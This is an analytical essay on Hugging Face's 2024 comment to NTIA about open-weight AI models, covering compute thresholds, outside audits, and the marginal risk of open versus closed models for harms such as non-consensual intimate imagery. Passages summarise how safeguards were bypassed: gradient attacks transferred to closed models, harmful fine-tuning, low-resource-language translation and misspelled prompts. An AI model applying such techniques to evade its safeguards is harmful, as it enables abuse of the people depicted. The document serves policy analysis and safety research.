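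A month later, DeepSeek trained the same base model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and called the result R1. By DeepSeek's figures, the score on a hard high school mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%, and the extra training took a small fraction of the original compute. A regulator who knew only the number of operations used in training would have rated V3 and R1 nearly the same. This is strong evidence for what Hugging Face told NTIA, though it appeared after the comment.

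NTIA used a different pair of models to show that numerical thresholds go out of date. Citing a programmer's blog post, it noted that Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Only the older model meets the order's requirement of tens of billions of parameters. This is a good argument against counting parameters, but it doesn't work well against counting operations. The table shows that Meta used nearly the same compute to train both models, because it trained the smaller one on more than seven times as much text.

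NTIA gave other examples of size being a poor guide to risk. Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, seemed to meet most of the order's definition with only about 7 billion parameters. Some other biological design tools have a few hundred million. People can make a deepfake video on a personal computer. In a passage about fake sexual images and cloned voices, Hugging Face had likewise written that the most concerning models fall well below the proposed thresholds.

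In place of a single number, NTIA suggested ten factors for policymakers to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the computing resources used in training
- the size, quality and confidentiality of the training data, and how hard it would be to reproduce
- the architecture and training methods
- the range of tasks the model can perform
- specific uses that could cause harm
- how many people, organizations and systems use the model or feel its effects
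- abilities that the developer didn't train for
- measured performance on particular tasks
- the kinds of information the model handles, such as text, images or genetic data

NTIA wrote that the importance of each factor would vary with the situation, and it didn't say how to combine them. The list is a sensible guide for an agency studying an existing model, but it would be hard to use as a legal definition because a company planning a training run couldn't tell from it whether the law applied.

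NTIA also observed in an endnote that progress could justify raising or lowering a threshold. It cited a claim by the former head of the AI company MosaicML that the cost of training a model of given ability falls by three quarters every year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in three years. Models trained with a fixed amount of compute would keep getting more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if thousands of people could afford to train such models, no agency could enforce the rule against them all, which is a reason to raise it.

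### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, and a less direct one than a model's capabilities. It still supports using compute because compute is fairly easy to measure. Compute can be used to identify models that deserve closer examination, and capability tests and risk estimates can then determine what to do about them. NTIA took a similar view when it called such thresholds a possible "first step."

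A compute threshold also has practical advantages. Developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Very large training runs need expensive data centers, so a high threshold affects a few rich companies but not universities or hobbyists. That ought to appeal to Hugging Face, whose users upload mostly small models.

Whether a crude filter is good enough depends on what it triggers. Including a harmless model wastes a little money if the developer only has to file a report or run some tests, but it could deprive researchers of a valuable model if the rule bans publishing weights. Missing a small but dangerous model is serious in both cases. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses a partial remedy, which is to set separate thresholds for particular domains. The executive order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations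 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Hugging Face proposed starting with voluntary reports, in which developers would disclose which repeatable evaluations they had run rather than the results of red teaming. This would have been weaker than existing policy, because the executive order already provided for the government to collect red-teaming results from developers of certain dual-use models. The government would also learn the least about developers with the most to hide, because reporting would be voluntary. The company didn't answer NTIA's next question, about more robust measures of risk.

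It did suggest extra scrutiny, including security audits, for models that use a lot of cloud computing because of their size or number of users. This is also a threshold, but it is based on deployment instead of training, and it would have applied mainly to the large sellers of closed models. A flaw in a service with 100 million users deserves attention, but a model that helped ten people make a weapon could fall far below the threshold.

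Elsewhere in the comment, Hugging Face praised the European Union's AI Office for being able to decide case by case which models might pose systemic risk. The EU's system nevertheless starts from compute. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after considering factors such as its data, abilities and number of users. Llama 3.1 405B is well over the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is well under it.

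The Commission also uses compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Its 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the original training compute. A clinic that fine-tunes Llama 3 8B with one pass through 300 letters of 1,000 tokens each would use about 1.4 × 10^16 operations. That is about one 50-millionth of what Meta used to train the model, so the clinic would not take on a developer's duties under this test.

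California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold as the revoked executive order. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither California nor the EU forbids developers from releasing the weights of models above its threshold.

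## Outside testing and audit as the case for openness

A compute threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look, but someone still has to evaluate them. In its comment to NTIA, Hugging Face argued that outsiders can't do this properly without open weights. This argument tied openness most directly to safety and accountability. The company gave four reasons: some tests need the weights, new tests are cheaper to develop on a local copy, developers' priorities differ from the public's, and results obtained through an API are unreliable. It concluded that good evaluation requires open-weight models "substantially similar to those used in commercial products."

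All four reasons have some merit, but it is less clear that they justify letting everyone download the weights rather than giving only testers access.

### Levels of access

Hugging Face twice cited *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which classifies the kinds of access auditors can have to a model and lists the tests each kind allows.

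| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends requests and reads the answers | Standard test sets, handwritten attacks, attacks developed on other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Runs any process on the model remotely but can't copy the weights | Gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal workings, fine-tuning |
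| White-box | The weights themselves | The ability to copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks on the data and the developer's methods |

A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An auditor with access to gradients can use them to adjust a request step by step to make a refusal less likely, rather than having to guess at changes and send each version to see what happens.

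Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can tell the chatbot that the user is conservative in some conversations and liberal in others, then compare the answers. Even if the answers look alike, other wording might have produced a difference. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a simple classifier to detect which kind of user the model is talking to. Casper and colleagues argue that if the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way.

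The research Hugging Face cited makes a good case that black-box testing misses a lot. But an auditor with de facto white-box access, meaning indirect access to a model's internals, can run every test that a person with a downloaded copy can run. The download adds only the ability to copy the model, which is what worries people about open weights.

### Tests that need the weights

Hugging Face's first example was energy use. A customer who sends a request through an API can't see how much electricity it consumes, so an outsider who wants to measure a model's energy use has to run the model on a machine they control.

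In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, two of whom worked at Hugging Face, measured the electricity used by 88 models. They chose ten tasks, such as classifying text and generating images, and three datasets for each. They ran 1,000 requests from each dataset ten times on a rented machine with Nvidia A100 chips, while software recorded the electricity used. Classifying text took an average of 0.002 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 requests, generating text took 0.047, and generating images took 2.9, about 1,450 times as much as classifying text.

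They also compared small specialized models with general-purpose ones doing the same job. On one set of science questions, the most efficient specialized models emitted about 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 answers and the general-purpose models about 10 grams. For BLOOMz-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights, they estimated how long it takes for use to consume as much energy as training did:

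(51,686 + 7,571) kWh ÷ 0.0001 kWh per request ≈ 593 million requests

The first two figures are the energy used for the original training and for later fine-tuning. At 10 million requests a day, the model would reach that point in about two months.

Nobody could have made these comparisons through an API, so the study supports the company's claim. But it doesn't show how much energy ChatGPT uses, and having ChatGPT's weights wouldn't settle that either. Luccioni and colleagues ran requests one at a time on one kind of chip. A commercial service may process many at once on different hardware, which changes the energy per request. The public needs the operator's meter readings to learn how much energy the service uses.

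The company's other examples were tests for memorized text, hidden bias and whether a model had seen the test questions in training. It said these tests require different levels of access, from the scores a model gives to possible next words to its internal activity. Developers could provide the scores through an API, and some already provide a few of them. The first reason is therefore correct for some tests, but others could be run without downloading the model if developers gave testers more access than a chat window provides.

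### Developing tests on a local copy

Researchers rarely design a good test on the first try. They change the wording, generate thousands of outputs, find a flaw in the method and start again. When they run a model on their own machine, they pay only for computing power, and nobody limits the number of requests.

Hugging Face gave its own research on image generators as an example. *Stable Bias*, a 2023 conference paper by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, compared two versions of the open-weight Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's closed DALL·E 2. The people in generated pictures don't exist, so they have no gender or ethnicity to count. To work around this, the team first generated 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that combined terms for gender and ethnicity. Software turned each picture into a list of numbers and sorted the pictures into 24 clusters by similarity. The team then asked each system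 for portraits of people in 146 professions and checked which clusters the portraits fell into.

The next table shows the percentage of portraits in clusters associated with the word "woman." It groups professions into fifths by the actual percentage of women in each profession's United States workforce.

| Professions | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
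|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

The pattern for race was similar. In the professions with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the workforce was Black. About 16% to 17% of Stable Diffusion's portraits for those professions fell into clusters associated with the word "Black," compared with 4.5% of DALL·E 2's. Clusters only roughly approximate how a viewer would see the person, so the differences between systems are more reliable than the comparison with the workforce.

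Having an open model may well have made this work cheaper, though Hugging Face gave NTIA no figures. But the most biased system was the closed one, which the team could test through an API because the method needs only pictures. Researchers have continued to test both kinds of model. *BiasIG* (2026) examined eight image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion, and found that the newer ones depict the sexes fairly evenly but still do badly on racial diversity. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measured gender and skin-tone bias in two closed systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5.

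### Developers' motives

A company about to sell a product has reasons to prefer tests that make the product look good, but Hugging Face said that developers often understate a model's faults without meaning to. The choice of metric can cause this. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right about 17% of the time. If a new version gets each digit right 90% of the time, it gets the whole sum right about 59% of the time, so the developer can report either steady improvement or a dramatic leap from the same answers.

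Outside testers can correct for this, but companies don't always let them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Hugging Face cited, reviewed the policies of seven developers and gathered the experiences of people who test models. The popular systems' terms of service banned much of what testers have to do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The paper reported that some researchers had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules, and the paper found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

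Some of this evidence is anecdotal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that they had heard mostly from people who went ahead with the research, which leaves out anyone too worried to try. But their account explains why so many testers used Meta's Llama 2, because they could run it on their own computers without an account that someone could close. Meta still had some control over them, since the license ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit.

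One reason to want independent testers is that their motives differ from those of developers, including developers of open models. Publishing Llama's weights lets other people check Meta's own test results, though it doesn't make Meta report them more honestly.

### Services that change

An API puts the provider's software between the tester and the model. The provider can replace the model, filter the answers or add words to a request before the model receives it. If a bias score improves between March and June, an outsider can't tell whether the provider retrained the model or changed the software around it.

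In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues couldn't rule out hidden changes to their DALL·E 2 prompts or be sure that they had used the same model on different days. OpenAI had announced in July 2022 that it had added a technique to make the system's pictures of people more diverse, and many users suspected that it did this by adding words to prompts. The DALL·E 2 figures in the table therefore describe some combination of the model and added software at the time of the test. Anyone who keeps the Stable Diffusion files can repeat the Stable Diffusion half of the experiment years from now.

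This advantage matters more for science than for accountability, because the public uses the service with its filters, and a test of the bare model may miss what users encounter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits partly because their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when auditors need more. Providers could also fix much of the reproducibility problem by keeping dated versions available and documenting what they do to requests and answers. A regulator could require both without asking for the weights.

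### What NTIA accepted

NTIA agreed with most of this argument. It called weights, together with data and source code, "a critical piece of any accountability regime." It said access to weights is necessary for most useful testing of foundation models, but not enough for more exhaustive testing.

NTIA expected outside audits to help in three ways. Developers can use the results to improve their next model. Audits can hold developers responsible for their safety checks and hold companies that use the models responsible for their choices. The public can also learn what AI is capable of and prepare for it. But NTIA warned that such a system might be hard to set up, partly because evaluations differ and people can't yet specify how models might fail.

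NTIA also accepted that open weights help safety research, since universities, nonprofits and individuals can take part without building a large model. It named research on vulnerabilities, the inner workings of models, and failures of watermarking, which were the subject of the Maryland study Delangue had cited to Congress. One of its examples was work with Llama 2 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. NTIA noted that OpenAI, which develops closed models, had introduced the method. On bias, NTIA wrote that a wider community of researchers could find and correct unfair treatment, and compared this to the civil rights movement's long history of collaborative testing.

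NTIA's claim that access to weights is "necessary for most useful testing" is too strong. Casper and colleagues list several kinds of test that need only black-box access, and the DALL·E 2 results came from one of these. Access to weights also doesn't require public release. NTIA noted elsewhere in the report that a developer could give the weights only to vetted researchers. It therefore endorsed the premise of Hugging Face's argument without showing that the conclusion follows. It didn't say whether the benefits to safety research outweigh the added risks of misuse and loss of control, because it thought models were changing too quickly to judge.

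### From open models to closed ones

Many of the most widely used AI products run on closed models, so it matters a great deal whether research on open models also applies to closed ones.

Attacks developed on one model often work on others. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to develop an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed ones. Hugging Face gave NTIA another example, in which researchers used Llama 2 to work out a method of extracting the last layer of a closed model through its API. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that flaws that work across different companies' systems are common.

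When an attack found on an open model also works on closed models, developers who hear about it in time can fix the flaw. It also helps attackers, who can practice unnoticed on a downloaded model and then turn to a closed one, a point NTIA made in its chapter on risks. A transferable attack is evidence that open models are useful for research, but whether closed models become safer depends on who finds the attack first and how fast the developer responds.

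Measurements carry over much less well from open systems to closed ones. Portraits from DALL·E 2, a closed system, were far more skewed toward men than those from the open Stable Diffusion models, so an estimate of DALL·E 2's bias based on the open models would have been badly wrong.

Researchers can use an open model to learn what to look for and how to measure it, but they still have to test the closed model itself. Hugging Face tried to narrow the gap between the two by asking for open models "substantially similar" to commercial ones. But similar ability doesn't guarantee similar faults. Two models may do equally well on an exam and still differ in how they treat women, because their developers used different training data and fine-tuned them differently. An open model can stand in for a particular commercial product only if the two are nearly the same model.

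### Access without public release

Casper and colleagues described three ways to let auditors examine a closed model thoroughly without much risk of a leak. First, the developer could run the auditors' tests on its own computers through a special research API. Auditors might practice on a mock version of the model, then submit their finished tests to run on the real one. Second, the developer could bring auditors to a secure room at its offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Third, laws and contracts could bind auditors to confidentiality and prohibit conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

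None of this is ready to use everywhere. Some information about a model's internal calculations could let an auditor reconstruct its weights, and how to design an API that is both secure and flexible is still an open research problem. Casper and colleagues also expect developers to restrict access unless the law requires them to provide it.

The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would need less new technology. Companies would promise not to close the accounts of people who test their systems in good faith, or to sue them, for instance under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In return, researchers would promptly report their findings and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Universities or the National AI Research Resource could decide who qualifies, so companies couldn't favor friendly researchers. Alternatively,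 companies could offer independently reviewed appeals of account suspensions. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety.

A safe harbor would remove much of the problem with developers' motives, but it wouldn't reveal a model's internal workings or stop a provider from changing the model halfway through a study. Secure white-box access could let auditors examine those workings, and a rule requiring providers to keep old versions could let them finish a study on the same model. Together these measures would cover most of what Hugging Face wanted for serious audits, and would apply to the products people actually use.

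They would do less for a graduate student who wants to spend six months trying half-formed ideas, and who may have no track record or clear plan to show a review board. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helps outsiders get into its programs, and that applicants elsewhere may never hear back. Deciding whom to admit is hard even for a willing company. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, a speaker from OpenAI said there was no clear framework for which evaluators to trust, or on what subjects. The strongest part of the case for openness is that public weights remove the need for this decision, so people whom no committee would have chosen may find important flaws.

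Outside testing doesn't require every new model to be public. A student could learn a lot from an older or smaller open model while vetted auditors examine the most powerful ones. Hugging Face could fairly object that some dangerous abilities may appear only in the most powerful models, so open research would always lag behind. But a mistaken release would also do the most harm in that case.

More recent proposals focus on reporting flaws. In a talk titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) argued that a company's own staff can't cover all the ways a system used around the world might fail, and proposed paying outsiders who find problems. The paper of the same name proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programs with legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. Its many authors include Rumman Chowdhury, who had testified alongside Delangue,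 and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face. None of the three proposals requires a developer to publish weights.

### Responsibility for modified models

Once a model's weights are public, other people can change them, and an earlier audit may no longer apply. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular image generators that other developers had built from Stable Diffusion. The results for gender and ethnicity varied with how each developer had adapted the model. A regulator who had approved the original based on its scores would have known little about the other 11.

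The clinic that summarizes specialists' letters would face the same problem. Suppose an auditor finds that the original model reports drug doses accurately, but the clinic's fine-tuning then makes it omit them. The original developer never saw the change, and the platform that hosted the original file had no part in it. The clinic made the change but may not have the skill to test for the omissions. Under the EU guidelines described earlier, such a small change wouldn't give the clinic a developer's duties, though it would still answer to its patients and to medical regulators.

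Responsibility is usually easier to trace with a closed model because one company runs the system, keeps the records and can correct a fault for every user. Hugging Face was right that such a company may hesitate to withdraw a profitable product, but a court or regulator knows which company to order to do it.

Hugging Face said that a platform can attach a warning to a faulty open model, steer users toward a safer one or take the file down, and that users can switch without waiting for a supplier. But taking the file down doesn't remove existing copies, and someone still has to tell a clinic that its model is faulty. Hugging Face suggested that organizations, such as the federal government, keep an inventory of the open models they use. An inventory would help a clinic or a government department find out which warnings apply to it, but people who have deliberately removed a model's safeguards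 are unlikely to keep one.

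## Comparing the harms of open and closed models

Marginal risk, the measure NTIA used, depends on what people would have done without open weights. For example, a man who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague could instead try a closed image generator, pay a stranger online or learn Photoshop.

Hugging Face and NTIA both argued in these terms. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) urged the same approach, and NTIA wrote that commenters generally agreed with it.

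### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked the idea out in detail a month before comments to NTIA were due. Most of the 25 authors were academics or worked for nonprofits, but they included Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Joelle Pineau of Meta. Hugging Face cited the paper in its comment. It asks anyone who thinks open models worsen some danger to do six things:

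1. Say who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of it happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

One of the paper's two worked examples is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. Its makers are mostly individuals or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target public figures and people they know. For years they made these images without open foundation models, using tools such as Photoshop. By 2020, a Telegram bot using cruder machine learning had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Social media platforms can remove such images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII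 coordinates removals across several platforms.

Open image models made it easier to fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned version, others can use it with no skill. The developer's guardrails are little help because users can get around them. It is also unrealistic to stop the spread of the underlying models, many of which run on an iPhone or a MacBook, but Kapoor and colleagues thought a crackdown on versions tailored for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) was both feasible and warranted. They concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for NCII. They judged the marginal risk low in their other example, software that searches for security flaws.

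They also graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff. It found that less than 1% of the material on forums devoted to it was photorealistic and computer-generated, that most of this came from the Stable Diffusion family of open models, and that a surge in such images would burden the police and moderators who look for real victims. Lakatos's study of non-consensual intimate images counted tens of millions of visitors to sites that make or share them, but didn't compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

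An incomplete study leaves the marginal risk unproven but doesn't show that it is small. Kapoor and colleagues were careful to make this distinction, but people who cite them in defense of open models do not always make it.

### Hugging Face's conditions

The company's March 2024 comment, Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments*, has a test of its own. It gives three conditions under which any model, open or closed, makes a danger worse:

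- the model gives attackers a new way to attack
- it lowers the overall cost of an attack, by making content or distribution cheaper
- the attackers couldn't build a tailored model themselves

It then gives three additional conditions under which open weights can be riskier than an API:

- the attack needs fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer
- software can easily recognize the malicious content as malicious
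- safeguards stand up to basic evasion, such as "jailbreaking," in which a user words a request so as to get past a model's refusals

Easily recognized malicious content counts against open weights because the company running a closed model sees every request and answer, so it can block whatever its software recognizes. If the software can't distinguish malware from an ordinary program, the company can't block the malware, and criminals can get it through the API. Robust safeguards matter for the same reason. Both conditions concern whether closed models' safeguards work, because if they don't, the public loses no protection when a developer publishes the weights.

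It is right to compare the harms of open models with those of closed ones, which defenders of closed models often fail to do. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, collected evidence on this for its own comment to NTIA (CDT, 2024). In one study, researchers fine-tuned Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on fewer than 100 harmful examples and largely undid the safeguards of both. In another, fine-tuning GPT-4 through its API on 340 examples undid its safeguards with a 95% success rate. Without fine-tuning, researchers bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translating the answers back.

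Those were language models from 2023, so the percentages are dated. The more lasting point is that a company can train its model against the Zulu trick after learning of it, and update every user at once. It can also screen the data customers submit for fine-tuning, which NTIA noted is not a reliable option once the weights are public.

Under Hugging Face's test as worded, open weights are riskier only if all three additional conditions hold, but the one about fine-tuning isn't necessary. Stable Diffusion came with a filter against sexual images, which users easily bypassed because they had the files. If a closed image generator's filter works and users remove an open one's, the open one is riskier even if nobody fine-tunes it.

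The other fault is treating safeguards as if they either work or fail, when most work partly. Suppose 1,000 people try to make fake nudes with a closed generator, and its filter stops 800 of them. The other 200 show that the filter can fail, but an open model without a filter would have let all 1,000 succeed. If the company then fixes a loophole and the filter stops 980, the open model's marginal harm rises from 800 extra people succeeding to 980, even though the open model hasn't changed.

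### NTIA's conditions

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open dual-use foundation models than with closed ones. It had to be greater than with other technology, including search engines and AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition. And future model releases had to add to the risk from models whose weights were already public.

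Hugging Face's test does not include NTIA's comparison with past releases. NTIA included it because restrictions work best on models that haven't been released yet. It said the comparison mattered most for policies that would restrict weights.

NTIA's comparison with closed models addresses the same issues as Hugging Face's conditions about APIs, but Hugging Face explained more about how to make the comparison, breaking it into things an investigator could check.

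### NCII under both tests

Hugging Face told NTIA that non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), in still images and video, "remains the most serious and pressing risk factor" of new foundation models. One reason it gave was the "disparate impact of openness," thereby conceding that openness matters more for this harm than for most. The table applies both tests to NCII.

| Test | Condition | NCII |
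|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | New way to attack | Partly: fakes are old, but tailored models of one person are new |
| Hugging Face | Lower cost | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Attackers can't build their own model | Yes for most offenders |
| Hugging Face | Needs fine-tuning the API lacks | Often, for private individuals |
| Hugging Face | Software can recognize the content | Mostly, if the service bans all sexual images |
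| Hugging Face | Safeguards resist evasion | Not always, but companies can repair them |
| NTIA | Worse than closed models | Yes |
| NTIA | Worse than other technology | Yes for Photoshop; no for small AI models |
| NTIA | Worse than weights already released | Not shown |

Hugging Face wrote that actors with medium resources can easily train the most concerning models from scratch. By the company's own test, that would make an open release matter less. But NTIA's report mentions high school students faking videos of their classmates, and those students are not going to train an image generator themselves. The company's point is stronger if one capable person trains a model and shares it, since everyone else then has it too. The harm would still come from a model with public weights, though a different publisher would have released it.

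NCII is easier to recognize than malware. Software can't tell from a picture whether the woman in it consented, but a service that refuses to make any sexual images only has to recognize nudity. That policy also blocks legitimate erotic art, so some people choose open models instead.

The Taylor Swift case is the best evidence for Hugging Face's side on evasion, because a closed model produced a notorious example of the harm that critics associate with open ones. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer, made with a Microsoft tool running OpenAI's closed DALL·E model, spread widely on social networks. CDT reported that users had got past the filters with misspellings. Hugging Face cited the case as an example of how people evade content moderation.

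Microsoft then changed its filters to catch the misspellings, which the publisher of an open model could not have done for copies already on other people's computers. CDT, which supports open models, called this a real structural difference. Closed generators also produce a famous person's face more easily than a colleague's, because their training data contains thousands of pictures of the famous person, while the user generally has to supply photographs of the colleague. Anyone blocked by Microsoft's new filters could still download Stable Diffusion, so as long as good open models are available, better safeguards on closed ones mostly deter people who won't go to the trouble of downloading an open one.

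NTIA concluded that open models increase the marginal risk of both NCII and child sexual abuse material, relative to existing closed models and technologies, mainly because they let people produce it faster and in greater volume. Making realistic fakes with photo editing tools took considerable skill and time, but a user now needs only a set of images for fine-tuning, or a "nudifying" app that someone else has built on an open model. NTIA warned that producers could make enough of this material to overwhelm platforms' safety teams and the police.

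The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't satisfy NTIA's own three comparisons. Stable Diffusion 1.5, NTIA's main example, has 860 million parameters. The executive order's definition began at tens of billions, and NTIA said no open text-to-image model then had more than 10 billion. The harm came from small models that counted as "other technology" in the test. These models were already public, so a future release would have to add to the existing harm. NTIA expected the threat to grow as models improved, which is plausible, but it didn't measure this. It acknowledged that its discussion of social harms extrapolated from models outside the order's definition.

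This bears out Hugging Face's remark that the most concerning models fall well below the proposed thresholds. A rule against publishing the weights of very large models would not have applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Openness still did harm in this case, and the clearest harm from open weights had already come from small models like this one.

### Whether openness helps against NCII

Hugging Face also told NTIA that openness "aids mitigation," because outsiders can study what contributes most to the harm, especially in the training data, and developers can then build safer models. For example, in December 2023 a Stanford researcher, David Thiel, reported child sexual abuse material in LAION, a public collection of image links and captions that developers of both open and closed models had used. CDT argued that nobody outside could have found the material if the dataset hadn't been open. A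 company that trained on the same images in private might never have discovered the material or disclosed it.

Like the Stanford scores, though, this supports disclosure rather than open weights. The discovery also helps only with later models, whose developers can clean the data before training. Everyone who has Stable Diffusion 1.5 still has a model trained on the old data.

The company also suggested limiting access to collections of harmful examples because, it said, fine-tuning a model for harm requires them. That may work for malware, but it may be a weaker safeguard against NCII. To make NCII, a user needs some pictures of the victim and a model that can draw naked bodies. Pornography for training the model is easy to find, and the pictures of the victim are often ordinary ones from social media, which no platform would treat as a dangerous dataset.

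Hugging Face's best proposal was to treat models built specifically for harassment or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) like malware, and to remove them under a platform's content rules. This distinguishes an illustrator's image generator from a version tuned to make fake nudes of a particular woman. British law now makes a similar distinction for child abuse imagery. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, says that Britain bans making or distributing models adapted to produce such imagery, and that making one can carry up to five years in prison.

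### The record to 2026

The best regular figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down. It doesn't count non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults, so its figures cover only part of the problem, though people use many of the same tools to make both.

In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. Girls made up 97% of the children in the illegal images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total grew 14%. Reports containing such material grew much faster, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

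In October, IWF (2026) warned that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported 6,310 and 4,512 respectively, counting only still images.

The 40% rise is measured from a low year. If the combined total grew by 14% to 8,029, it was about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. So the number of stills must have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to thousands. Even so, the charity found nearly as many stills in six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

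Children themselves report the cases most like non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). InternetUA reports that a service where children can request the removal of sexual images of themselves received 420 reports in which the child believed someone had faked or altered the picture, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

These figures count what people reported or analysts found, so they depend partly on how hard anyone looked. IWF says that AI-generated material is still a small share of what it deals with. The totals also don't separate open models from closed ones. IWF describes a kind of fine-tuning that takes few resources and can produce realistic fakes of a particular child from as few as 20 pictures, and this normally requires the model's weights. But it also describes all-in-one applications that take little effort to use, and abusive images on chatbot services on the ordinary web. Users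 of these applications and services may not know which model is behind them.

Hugging Face was therefore right in 2024 about which harm to worry about first. The figures contain no evidence that openness has brought this harm under control, but they can't show how much worse it would be if researchers had never been able to inspect LAION.

### Disinformation

NTIA asked whether governments or other groups could use open weights to threaten democracy. Hugging Face answered that running models with realistic output is expensive, often more expensive than paying people, and that costs "do not always favor" using a language model for disinformation. It cited an article from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about how much money language models could save propagandists.

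That was a generous reading of the source. Kapoor and colleagues graded the cost analysis by the same researcher, Micah Musser, and said it gave evidence that models make content cheaper to generate. The savings depend on what share of a model's drafts are usable. If a propagandist pays workers $10 an hour, a person who writes five posts an hour costs $2 per post. A person who only checks a model's drafts, at 50 an hour, costs 20 cents per draft. If one draft in twenty is usable, each usable post costs $4, which is more than the human-written post. If one in four is usable, the cost falls to 80 cents.

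"Not always" was true on those terms, but it was a poor basis for policy because models were bound to write better drafts. Small open-weight models now write fluent posts in many languages on an ordinary computer. A better argument would have started from some researchers' view that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is getting anyone to see and believe the content. Kapoor and colleagues thought that running fake accounts and avoiding moderators probably cost more than writing the content. If so, cheaper text changes little, whether it comes from an open or a closed model.

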